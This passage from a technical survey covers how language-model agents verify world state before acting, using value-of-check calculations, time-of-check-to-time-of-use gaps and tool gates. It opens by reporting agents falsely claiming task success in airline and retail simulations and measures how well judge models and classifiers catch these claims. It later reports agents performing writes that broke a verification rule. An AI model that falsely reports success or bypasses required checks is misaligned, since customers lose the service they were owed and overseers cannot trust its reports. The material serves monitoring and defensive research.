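False claims made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed problems before the conversation ended. But telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, and it differed from the others in many other ways.

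A company might ask another language model to read the transcripts and find false claims of success. Advani tested five models as judges, with several prompts, and measured how often each gave a higher suspicion score to a random false success than to a random real one. Guessing would do so half the time. The best combination of model and prompt did so 64% of the time when the agent's closing message was removed, and 58% when it was included. The judges generally rated a run as more complete when the agent sounded confident, whether or not it had succeeded. Giving them the full task specification didn't solve the problem.

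All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But a judge that reads only a transcript has the same difficulty as the agent. If no tool result shows whether the refund exists, the judge has to guess.

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the words in past runs. Like Pettersson's monitors, they learn what a failing run looks like without a model of the task. On tasks that were not in the training data, they scored 83% to 85% by the same measure. One of them illustrates the effect of a threshold. About 70 in every 1,000 runs it classified were false successes, and the rest were real. Advani's figures imply roughly these results per 1,000 runs.

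| Runs sent to a human | False successes caught | False successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 62 | 8 | 138 |

Going from 50 to 100 reviews catches 14 more false successes but adds 36 false alarms. The next 100 reviews catch only 12 more false successes and add 88 false alarms. An airline might stop at 100 reviews for small refunds and continue to 200 for large ones.

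Advani also reports that the classifier catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The judges worked on a smaller sample of about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. A reviewer who looks at a tenth of those runs can find at most 21% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge, so the judge's 13% is less bad than it looks beside the classifier's 72%. The earlier scores, 64% and about 83%, give a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

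The classifier's score fell to about 67% when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round. It had mostly learned how agents talk when they fail in one kind of job. A similar classifier recovered most of the loss with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain.

Some agents use a judge during the task. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, after each subgoal, a language model reads the current web page and the agent's recent actions to check whether the intended effects hold. The agent then continues, tries again or replans. This judge has an advantage over one that reads only a conversation, because the page shows at least part of the world. But if it wrongly accepts a subgoal, the agent starts the next one with a false precondition, and if it wrongly rejects one, the agent may submit the same order twice. The benefit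 of replanning reported earlier also depends on this model's judgments, because it determined which subgoals counted as complete.

People can also miss a failure that a program has detected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) investigated 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, Wu counted at least 28 times when an error signal never reached a person in a form they could act on.

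### Checking without relying on the agent's account

Advani concludes that high-stakes uses probably need to compare what the agent did directly with the state of the environment. For the migration, this means querying the state after each step.

| Step | The tool reports | The agent can check | The check can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | "Exported" | Number of records in F | Damaged names or addresses |
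| Load | "Loaded" | Number and checksum of the records in both databases | An error that was already in the old database |
| Delete | "Deleted" | List of remaining databases | Deletion of the wrong database, if the agent looks only for the old name on the wrong server |

A check works best if it doesn't depend on the action it is testing. If the load tool counts the records it has sent and the agent compares that number with F, the two may match even though the new database rejected half the records. The agent has to count the records that the new database accepted.

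Every check also depends on some assumption. Bjäreland encountered this problem in industrial controllers, which can repeat the same recovery forever. Suppose the pressure in a tank drops, the controller goes back a few steps to restore it, and the pressure drops again. The cause may be an assumption missing from the controller's model, and the controller can't detect that error using the same model. Bjäreland's solution is to assume that one part of the system, such as the actuators, works perfectly, and to use the model of that part as the reference. In the migration, the old database can serve as the reference for both F and the new database, but only until step 3.

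## Deciding when a check is worth making, and whether agents make it

Every check uses time, tool calls and sometimes money, so an agent has to choose which ones to make. Boutilier's *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* starts from two extremes. At one extreme, a monitor watches every precondition of every remaining step, from when it becomes true until the plan uses it. This reveals failures early, but most checks will find nothing wrong, and some failures go away on their own. A traffic jam on a road that a driver will reach in several hours may have cleared by then. At the other extreme, a monitor looks only at the current state and reacts once something has gone wrong. This requires much less checking, but a driver who notices a jam only when stuck in it has already passed the best detours.

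### What a check is worth

In Boutilier's example, a driver wants to go from A to C through B, and the road from B to C may be closed. A driver who checks at B and learns of a closure takes the best detour from there. A driver who doesn't check runs into the closure and has to find a way out. A perfect check at B is therefore worth

Pr(road closed) × (value of the best detour from B − value of the trip after running into the closure).

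The driver should check if this is more than the check costs.

The formula also applies to the database migration. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the export is incomplete. If it is incomplete and the agent deletes the old database, the company loses 10,000. If the agent finds out before the deletion, it can redo the export at a cost of 50. A perfect check just before the deletion is therefore worth up to 0.02 × (10,000 − 50) = 199.

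The agent doesn't need an accurate probability to use this result. A query that costs 0.10 is worth making even if only one export in 90,000 is incomplete, and low-cost checks before irreversible steps are nearly always worthwhile.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one flags 80% of incomplete exports and 5% of complete ones, and the agent redoes every flagged export.

| Export | Result | Probability | Cost | Average cost |
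|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Flagged | 1.6% | 50 | 0.80 |
| Incomplete | Passed | 0.4% | 10,000 | 40.00 |
| Complete | Flagged | 4.9% | 50 | 2.45 |
| Complete | Passed | 93.1% | 0 | 0.00 |

The check lowers the average cost from 200 to 43.25, so it is worth about 157. Three quarters of its warnings are false, but these false alarms add only 2.45 to the average cost, while missed failures add 40. Making the check more sensitive would therefore be worthwhile even if it produced many more false alarms.

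### When a check can change the decision

An agent that would delete the old database whatever the check found would gain nothing from checking. After a warning, the probability that the export is incomplete is about 25%, so the expected loss from deleting is 2,462. After a pass, the probability is 0.43% and the expected loss is 43. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these losses average 200, the same as before the check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove this for any fixed action and conclude that information has value only if it can change what the agent does.

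A perfect check is worth 199 only if the agent would otherwise delete the old database without checking. Suppose the agent can redo the export with a slower method that always works. Redoing every export without checking costs 50, which is better than an average loss of 200. A perfect check then only saves the agent from redoing the 98% of exports that were fine, so it is worth 49. The imperfect check is worth 50 − 43.25, or about 7.

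Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, give a formula for this. If *q* is the probability that a stored fact is wrong, a perfect check is worth

min{*q* × loss from relying on the fact when it is wrong, (1 − *q*) × gain forgone by not relying on it when it is right}.

In the migration, the two terms are 0.02 × 9,950 = 199 and 0.98 × 50 = 49. The value of checking shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain that the export succeeded or that it failed. An agent that is almost sure the export failed should redo it without checking.

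The stakes matter as well as the probability. The next table varies the loss from a bad deletion and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| Loss from a bad deletion | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check | Value of the imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Delete | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Delete | 19 | 13 |
| 2,500 | Either | 49 | 37 |
| 10,000 | Redo the export | 49 | 7 |
| 20,000 | Redo the export | 49 | 0 |

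When the loss is only 100, the agent should delete even after a warning, because the warning is probably false. When the loss is 20,000, the agent should redo the export even after a pass, because a 0.43% chance of losing 20,000 is an average loss of 86. The check is most useful for losses between these two. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, as the stakes rise, an agent's best choice can change from acting at once, to checking first, to declining without a check. In their example, an agent with a customer's address from sixty days ago can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

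When the stakes are high, an agent therefore needs a better check or several checks. With a loss of 20,000, two imperfect checks with independent errors are worth about 28 together, although either one alone is worth nothing. An agent that values checks one at a time would make neither, so the method that Wang and colleagues propose looks two checks ahead. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, the method spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information.

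### Planning checks for a whole plan

Whether to check now also depends on what the agent could check later. If the best detour from B is almost as good as the best detour from A, the driver can wait until B to check the road. If the detour from A is much better, the driver should check before leaving. Boutilier's full model plans all these decisions together. It needs to know:

- how likely each precondition is to fail, or to recover, between one step and the next
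- what happens if the agent attempts a step whose precondition has failed
- the value of the best alternative plan at each point
- the cost of each check and how often it gives a wrong result.

With these inputs, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the true state and acts on the probabilities of the possible states. Before every step, it decides which preconditions to check, and then whether to continue or switch to the alternative plan.

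A plan with *n* preconditions has 2^*n* possible states, up to 2^*n* sets of checks, and up to 2^*n* combinations of results. For three steps that is at most eight of each, but the solver also has to compute what to do after every possible series of results. It took 2.7 hours to solve one easy three-step problem on a 550 MHz computer, and Boutilier stopped it on another after 21 hours.

His approximation treats each precondition as a separate small problem and assumes that nothing else can fail. Each problem has two states, one check and two possible results, so it is quick to solve. During execution, the agent makes every check that any of the solutions recommends, and gives up the plan if any of them recommends giving up. The easy three-step problem now took about 6 seconds, and a 400-step plan took about four hours.

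This can make the agent too optimistic. If ten independent preconditions are each 95% likely to hold, no single one is much reason to abandon the plan, but the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. A second version accounts for possible later failures by working backwards from the last step and reducing the value of continuing. On a five-step problem, it improved the value of the agent's decisions by almost 11% on average when each precondition was about 80% to 90% likely to hold.

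Boutilier could compare his approximations with the exact solution only on the easy three-step problem. Over 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities, both versions came within 5% of the best possible value on average. The worst errors were 17% for the simple version and 14% for the corrected one. The simple version always chose correctly when every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, but this was a fairly easy test because the checks were unreliable. If a precondition had a 90% chance of holding, a report that it had failed would usually have been wrong.

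Both versions also assume that preconditions fail independently, but in the migration, one disk crash could destroy both F and the new database. Boutilier thought handling such linked failures would be critical for many applications but fairly easy to add. He also suggested considering checks only at critical points, after which giving up the plan has much worse consequences. In the migration, the obvious critical point is just before the deletion.

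### Estimating doubt and sharing out checks

A language agent seldom has the probabilities that this model needs. It could use its language model's reported confidence, but Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, warn that this is unreliable when the language model is confidently wrong. For each fact, their method combines the reported uncertainty with the fact's importance to the task, its connection to the next action and the time since it was last checked. The agent then checks the fact with the highest total, if that total passes a threshold and the agent has checks left.

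Time since the last check can also give a probability directly. Wu and colleagues assume that a fact changes at a rate *λ* and changes back at a rate *μ*. If the agent knows that the fact is true now, the probability that it is false after time *t* is

*λ*/(*λ* + *μ*) × (1 − e^(−(*λ* + *μ*)*t*)).

Suppose the server with the new database goes down at a rate of 0.01 per hour and comes back at 0.03 per hour. An hour after a successful check, the chance that the server is down is 1%. After a day the chance is 15%, and it never exceeds 25%. A language agent could use such an estimate the way Shakey used the growing error in its position, and check again when the doubt becomes large enough to matter.

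Wu and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where paths closed and settings changed without notice. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, began with 26 correct pieces of information. Without rechecking, it succeeded in 86% of the steps that relied on information that was still true and 6% of those that relied on information that had become false. Their method weighs each recheck against the task steps it would displace. With no limit on rechecks, they took up 11% of the agent's steps. A policy of rechecking whenever there was doubt used 71%, and its success rate was still 4.5 percentage points below that of a version of the method with limited rechecks. The method needed fewer rechecks partly because an action that succeeds also confirms the facts it relied on.

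Some tasks require an agent to check the same thing repeatedly, such as a supplier's website that will show when goods have passed inspection and an order can be released. Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a check would improve the agent's current decision. On a benchmark of week-long simulations, agents using this model made 42% to 54% fewer checks with almost no loss of quality. When checks were very scarce, training the model on schedules that had saved some for later helped. Most of these tests used Llama-3-8B, another small and fairly old model.

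### The gap between check and use

A fact can change between the time an agent checks it and the time the agent acts on it. Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks who owns a file and then opens it by name, but an attacker swaps the file in between. Research on this problem in language agents is recent, and a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), listed only two papers on it.

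*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of the two, examined 66 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work, each of which needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something that a later call relied on staying unchanged. These are opportunities for error, not actual failures. Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage such plans only reduced the number of exposed GPT-4o plans from 55 to 53. Combining the two calls into one tool worked better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call.

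Web pages change often, so browser agents are especially exposed. After an agent decides to click a link, an advertisement may load over it before the click arrives. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents in *Atomicity for Agents* and found that the problem was widespread. Their remedy records changes to the page while the model is thinking and checks this record just before the agent acts. If a change could affect the action, the agent stops and tells the user. The check shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from several seconds to about a tenth of a second.

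Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated the effect of the gap from other difficulties. In one condition, the agent saw a changing screen, but its response remained valid until it acted. In the other, it saw the same images at the same times, but the task moved on while it was thinking. One agent's success rate fell from 96% in the first condition to 29% in the second. In another experiment, an agent had to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds it always missed, because it aimed at where the balloon had been when it started thinking. When the program around the model updated the position just before the click, the agent always succeeded, although its response time did not change.

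An update like this works only if the action is still right. Otherwise, the model needs time to choose another, which may also come too late. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, save some of that time by having a small model monitor the screen while the main model is reasoning. The small model interrupts the main one when, for example, a new dialog box appears, and cancels an action whose target has gone. This raised the success rate of an agent with a large model from 39.5% to 44.2% on a benchmark of changing web pages.

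Su and colleagues cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Whether that is too long depends on how fast the relevant facts change. Suppose someone alters the new customer database about once every 100 hours. The chance of a change in 6.5 seconds is about 1 in 55,000, but if the agent compares the databases on Friday evening and deletes the old one 60 hours later, the chance is 45%. Repeating the comparison just before the deletion removes nearly all of that risk. However, even a short gap may be enough for an attacker who can choose when to make a change.

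A company could handle the deletion with a single tool that blocks changes to both databases, compares them and deletes the old one only if they match. Nobody could then alter the records between the comparison and the deletion, although a manager could still withdraw the authorisation.

### Whether agents look before they act

These remedies help an agent whose observation has gone out of date. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured how often agents observe the state at all before acting. They wrote 50 planning tasks in ordinary language, such as moving packages between cities, assigning patients to hospital beds and distributing traffic between servers. Each task had a formal model, hidden from the agent, that determined whether each action was possible. Ten tasks had no solution.

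In the 600 online episodes, the agents used separate calls to query the state and to change it. If an agent attempted an action whose preconditions were false, the episode ended in failure. The instructions warned the agents of this and advised them to query the state when unsure. Each query used one call, but in solvable tasks every agent had enough calls to query the state before each step of the shortest plan.

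The agents queried the state before only 7.3% of their actions. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries. In 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never queried the state. Violated preconditions caused 84% of the failures on solvable tasks.

An ideal agent would not have needed the queries, because it could work out the state from the task description and nothing changed except through its own actions. But around two thirds of these agents' episodes on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action, so roughly one action in eight was impossible. By Boutilier's formula, a query that prevented such errors would have been well worth a single call. The experiment doesn't show how often a query would have prevented them, because an agent might read the state and still choose badly.

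The agents did worse than models that wrote a whole plan in advance. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks with its best method for planning in advance, but at most 40% when acting step by step. Lack of queries can't explain this gap either, because a model that plans in advance can't make any queries. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

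Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it, did not help. On solvable tasks, impossible actions ended 66% of episodes with the critic and 67% without it. Another 15% of episodes with the critic ran out of calls because each rejected proposal used one up. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not query the state, so it had no new evidence to correct a false belief.

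The models also recognised that a task had no solution in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%), counting both online episodes and plans written in advance. More than half of the correct answers from advance planning came from one task, in which a robot had no gripper that could ever pick anything up. The models falsely claimed that a task was impossible only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. The problem was therefore more that they hardly ever concluded a task was impossible than that they weighed the two possibilities badly.

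### Newer models

That study tested four older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which reasons at length before answering. Studies of newer models have measured other things, so they don't provide a newer value for the 7.3% figure, but they show whether extended reasoning makes checks unnecessary.

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, tested this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. Before each action that would change something, their method has the model state what the action should achieve and list specific ways it could be wrong. The model then tests each suspicion with read-only calls and acts only if it confirms none of them. In one example, an agent must split a dinner bill among the guests. Checks for supporting evidence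 would pass because the amount and the guest list are both correct, but a check for what could be wrong might find a message from a guest who cancelled.

The researchers tested the method on 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps described earlier. They compared it with plain ReAct and with ACCORD, which looks for evidence in favour of an action.

| Method | Success without reasoning mode | Success with reasoning mode |
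|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| ACCORD | 55.0% | 63.5% |
| Attempted refutation | 81.5% | 84.7% |

Reasoning mode improved plain ReAct by 10 points, while attempted refutation improved it by 33 points without reasoning mode and by 26 with it. At least for this model, more reasoning was not a substitute for checking. The comparison with ACCORD suggests that what the agent looks for also matters. ACCORD's developers reported a higher score with reasoning mode, 69.8%, but that is still well below 84.7%.

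Newer models are also better at recognising impossible tasks, though the tests differ. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 such tasks by removing a tool that every successful run had used. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued with 23.5% of them, and the weakest of the nine models, Qwen3.5-9B, with 73.9%. Switching on reasoning mode reduced these errors. But the researchers told every model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and an agent without that instruction might do worse. A missing tool is also probably easier to notice than a goal that no sequence of actions can reach. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), models recognised contradictory requirements much more often than missing information, which they tended to invent. If the same pattern held in the migration, an agent would notice when two instructions conflict but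 make up the name of an unspecified database.

Current models also act on outdated information. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes some of the commands while an agent is working and counts the agent's calls to commands that no longer work. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 such calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Some of these calls may have been sensible, since trying an old command is an easy way to find out whether it still works, provided that a failed call does no harm. Giving the agents a memory cut these calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

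A high number of queries also doesn't show that an agent is checking its assumptions. In a case from *STT-Arena* (2026), an agent assumed that a field had an irrigation schedule and requested it by a guessed name. The tool returned a message that no such schedule existed. The agent then made more than 20 further requests with other guessed names. All were read-only, but none tested whether the field had a schedule at all.

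## Extracting preconditions from tool calls and enforcing them

Since agents seldom query the state before they act, the program around the model can do it for them. A gate is a check outside the model that stops a tool call unless a stated precondition holds. Building one requires obtaining the preconditions, choosing what to test them against, and deciding whether a failed test should block the call or only produce a warning.

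### Reading conditions off a command

Some preconditions are visible in the tool call itself. The command `python reproduce.py` can work only if the current folder contains a file called `reproduce.py`. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts such conditions from a coding agent's commands and tests them before the commands run.

They first measured how often agents get these conditions wrong. In 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, they confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 tool calls (8%) were based on a false assumption about the environment.

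| What the call got wrong | Share of invalid calls |
|---|---|
| A file, a path or the current folder | 43.3% |
| A Python package, or a name inside one | 41.9% |
| The form of the call, or the state of the editor | 14.7% |
| A software version | 0.04% |

A schema check would have caught only the 12.7% of invalid calls whose arguments had the wrong form. After the other errors, an agent that got the intended command to work typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens to do so. In 30% of the cases the researchers traced, the agent never tried the command again.

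Shan and colleagues found these calls by searching for error messages, so their count leaves out any call that relied on a false condition but ran without an error. For example, it would not include an agent's call to delete the old database before loading the records.

StateMirror treats a call *a* as carrying a set of implicit conditions φ(*a*). A probe ψ(*p*, *s*) tests whether condition *p* is true in the current state *s*. The violated conditions are

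*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false},

and the call is invalid if this set contains anything.

To find φ(*a*), StateMirror parses the command. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror also parses the script into a syntax tree to find what it imports and which files it opens. For example, from the line `from dvc import DVC`, it extracts the conditions that Python can import the package `dvc` and that the package defines the name `DVC`. In this case the package existed but did not define the name, so the import would have failed. The conditions also depend on the operation, since reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one usually requires only the folder to exist.

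The read-only probes check folders, package definitions and tool signatures without running the command. One agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file. The tool treats the second argument as a file name, so StateMirror looked for a file called `100` and found none.

If StateMirror can't work out a value by reading the code, such as a path that the script will assemble while running, it omits the condition. If it has a condition but can't reliably test it, it lets the condition pass and records the uncertainty. Both rules reduce false alarms but cause StateMirror to miss more errors.

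### What extraction catches and what it misses

The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Experts had labelled 1,401 of these actions invalid. StateMirror flagged 72% of the invalid actions (recall 0.722), and 94% of the actions it flagged were invalid (precision 0.940). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.817. Checks took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens.

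Three language models judged the same actions, and the best had an F1 score of 0.604 and took about 18 seconds per action. The models received a condensed description of the repository, while StateMirror could inspect it directly, so the comparison mainly shows the value of inspecting the environment. It doesn't show how well language models would judge if they could make the same queries.

StateMirror missed 390 invalid actions. Of these misses, 288 arose while it was extracting conditions or reconstructing the files involved, and only 13 came from the probes. It had extracted at least one condition from 98% of the invalid actions, but often not the one that was false. It typically overlooked file names passed to library functions and requirements hidden in command-line options. Following a script's imports two levels deeper caught 8 more invalid actions but added 11 false alarms.

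Recall fell to 0.532 on invalid calls from runs that eventually succeeded. Many of those errors arose only while a program was running, such as when an object lacked an attribute or a temporary file was missing, so inspecting the code and folders beforehand can't reliably reveal them.

More than half of the test actions were invalid, which makes high precision easier than in normal use, where most calls are fine. But StateMirror also did well with a live agent. It checked 3,829 actions over 385 tasks and issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the actions it warned about failed immediately. Warnings occurred in 13% of the tasks, whereas 44% of the older SWE-agent runs had contained an invalid call. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, although StateMirror doesn't catch them all.

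Warning and blocking need different rules. A programmer may run a test to see which package is missing, and blocking the test would prevent them from finding out. In blocking mode, StateMirror therefore stops a command only if a condition necessary for it is violated, such as the existence of a file it reads. It allows commands that would create the missing file and test runs that would report a missing dependency.

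Shan and colleagues compared the two modes on 79 runs in which StateMirror had found an error worth blocking. They replayed each run up to that point and let the agent continue with blocking switched on. Blocking reduced the agent's time by 15.8% and its tokens by 11.8%. The 79 runs came from a set of 475, so the reduction in tokens over the whole set would be about 2% if the other runs used a similar number each. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks in each mode.

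It isn't surprising that success didn't change, because almost every command that StateMirror blocks would have failed anyway with an error. Extraction works best for conditions that the environment already enforces. From `delete_database(name="customers_old")`, a similar program could extract the condition that a database of that name exists, which the server would check itself. The new database and its records don't appear in the call, so the program couldn't extract a condition about them. The commands in the earlier example, where three files overwrote one another under the name `archive`, would also have passed, because the files to be moved and the parent folder all existed.

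### Conditions that people write

If a tool will go ahead without a precondition, someone who knows what the tool is for usually has to supply that condition. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a contract to each tool, using a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced for programs in 1969:

{*P*} *t* {*Q*}.

*P* is what must be true before tool *t* runs, and *Q* is what must be true of its result. ToolGate keeps a list of trusted facts and selects only from tools whose *P* is true according to the list. After a tool runs, ToolGate tests *Q*. If the result passes, ToolGate adds the relevant facts to the list. If not, it discards the result and tries another tool.

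In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what the weather is like in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but its contract also requires a humidity reading, so ToolGate discards the result and calls a second weather service, which supplies one. The first result would have been enough, since the user hadn't asked about humidity.

Liu and colleagues switched off parts of the contracts to see what each part contributed. The following are the average success rates with GPT-5.2 on three kinds of task from MCP-Universe, a benchmark built on real services such as maps and code repositories.

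| Version of ToolGate | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full contracts | 57.0% |
| No preconditions | 52.5% |
| No postconditions | 46.2% |
| Neither | 37.6% |

The benchmark has only 118 tasks of these kinds, so the preconditions account for about five more solved tasks. Postconditions made a bigger difference, partly because tools often report success and return nothing. More than half of the 11.8% of calls that failed a postcondition had returned empty results. Preconditions stopped 17.6% of calls, mostly because they contained an invented value or used the wrong format. Only 4.1% of calls lacked something that an earlier step should have provided, which is the kind of failure a triangle table is designed to show.

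ToolGate tests *P* against its own list of facts rather than the world, and that list can go out of date, as an agent's record can. Discarding a result also doesn't undo the action that produced it. That doesn't matter for a weather report, but if a payment tool took the money and returned a receipt with a missing field, ToolGate would discard the receipt and move on to a second payment tool.

In *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) write preconditions as short Python functions. For example, `is_authenticated(scope="github:write")` checks that the agent has permission to change a code repository, and `milestone_reached("plan_confirmed")` could block a deletion tool until the plan is approved. Before each turn, their program selects up to ten tools that fit the user's request and whose preconditions hold. The model sees the full definitions of these tools and only a short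 summary of the rest. The program rejects any call to a tool it hasn't selected.

In a simulated setup with 120 tools, this cut the tool definitions in the prompt from about 47,300 tokens per turn to 2,400. The preconditions contributed little to the saving, since the prompt used about 2,460 tokens without them. Sadani and Kumar also give a success rate of 94.2% with preconditions and 90.6% without, but they calculated these rates from token counts and other people's published results. No agent attempted the tasks, so the rates aren't evidence that preconditions help. The design also tests the conditions before the model starts thinking, so they can become false before the call.

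*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) runs similar Python functions on a call's arguments and the database's current contents just before the call. The benchmark's tools accepted actions that broke the company's policy, and returned no error. Blocking these actions raised task success, because they would have corrupted the database and made the task impossible to complete. StateMirror's blocking saved effort but solved no more tasks, because its agents could already learn from the error messages.

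### Where to put the gate

A program can state a condition in a prompt without enforcing it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints that programs place on their calls to language models. The programs enforced 78% of them. The rest appeared only in the prompt, as requests the model could ignore. In one trading agent, for example, the prompt limits the model to eight market indicators and requires their exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Prompt-only constraints were almost as common where the model's output influenced a decision (20.5%) as elsewhere (22.1%).

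In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested ways to enforce the rule that agents working for a simulated bank must verify a customer's identity before making any change, such as closing an account. They compared the following methods on 97 tasks.

- *Written instructions.* Three files in the prompt, about 4,600 tokens in total, describe the bank's procedures, including verification.
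- *A state machine.* Code moves the conversation through phases such as greeting, verification, planning and execution, and offers the model different tools in each. When the conversation enters the execution phase, the code checks whether verification has succeeded and, if not, sends the conversation back.
- *A gate on the write tools.* The model has all its tools and chooses its own course. If it calls a tool that changes something before verification has succeeded, the program intercepts the call and returns a request to verify the customer.

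They tested the gate with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, giving the model the bank documents it needed for each task.

| Method | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra enforcement | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Gate on the write tools | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

The agent with the gate made 467 writes, none of them before verification. With written instructions, the same model's success rate was 0.484, and violations did not fall significantly.

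The state machine's check depends on which phase the code infers the conversation is in. If the code classifies the phase as general advice or confirmation of a finished request, it skips the check, and a write can still go through. The gate tests the write wherever it occurs in the conversation, so it doesn't depend on identifying the phase correctly.

Wrong guesses about the phase probably also explain much of the fall in task success, since a model in the wrong phase lacks the tools it needs. The state machine also made the model redo replies that weren't in the expected form, and agents using it got stuck retrying the same failing tool up to six times as often as unaided agents. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the share of writes with correct arguments fell from 72% to 53%. The gate, by contrast, interferes only when the agent breaks the rule.

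The agent succeeded in 47 of 96 tasks with the gate and 43 of 93 without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The cost more than doubled, partly because verification made some conversations longer. The gate allowed no violations, but any correctly programmed gate of this kind would achieve that with any model. It was less certain whether agents would still finish their tasks, and Lim and colleagues tested this only with a model that had broken the rule in 4 of 93 tasks without the gate. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 41.7% of tasks under the same conditions. A gate would interrupt that model far more often, and nobody has measured how well it would recover.

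The written instructions reduced Haiku's violations to 15.6%, but its task success fell from 0.250 to 0.156. The state machine reduced violations to 11.7%, but with a success rate of only 0.053. The researchers tried ten combinations of model and document search, and instructions significantly reduced violations in three of them, all of which had a high rate to begin with.

These rates also depend on which model simulates the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer, but in only 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. A company that tests its agent with cooperative customers could therefore underestimate how often the agent would break the rule with less cooperative ones. A gate that checks every write would enforce the rule whichever model played the customer.

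The gate has to cover every write, though. In the migration, a gate on `delete_database` doesn't protect the database if the agent can also send `DROP DATABASE customers_old` through a general database tool. The company could extend the gate to parse database commands, but that would bring back the extraction errors that StateMirror makes with shell commands. A safer solution is to deny the agent's account permission to delete databases and give that permission only to the combined compare-and-delete tool described earlier.

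### Checking the whole plan first

A gate tests one call at a time, so it may stop an agent halfway through a plan that could never have worked. The alternative is to check the plan before the agent acts. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) develops measures of whether such checks change the steps an agent takes, not just the final outcome.

They call a tool call executable if the tool is available, its arguments have the right form, its explicit preconditions hold and any values it uses from earlier steps exist. A prefix is the first *k* calls of a run, and it is executable if every call in it is. For a run of *T* calls, the main measures are:

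- *first-error depth* (FED), the position of the first call that isn't executable, or *T* + 1 if there is none
- the *prefix executability curve*, the share of runs that get through at least *k* calls without an error, for each *k*
- the *trajectory executability rate*, the share of runs in which every call is executable
- the *normalised area*, the average of (FED − 1)/*T*, which is the share of a run that comes before its first error
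- the *recovery rate*, the share of runs with an error that still complete the task.

Suppose an agent has to delete a contact. It first passes the contact's phone number to a tool that requires an internal identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The task is complete, but the first-error depth is 1, so the run scores zero on both the trajectory executability rate and the normalised area.

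The researchers compared four kinds of agent. The first used plain ReAct, deciding each step as it went. The second wrote a plan first but was free to ignore it. The third received a plan as an explicit guide. The fourth also received a plan as a guide, but only after a language model had checked it for missing tools, wrong arguments, unmet preconditions and values that no earlier step would supply. If the plan failed the check, the planner revised it, up to a limit of five versions. The results with GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, were as follows:

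| Agent | Task success | Fully executable runs | Recovery after an error |
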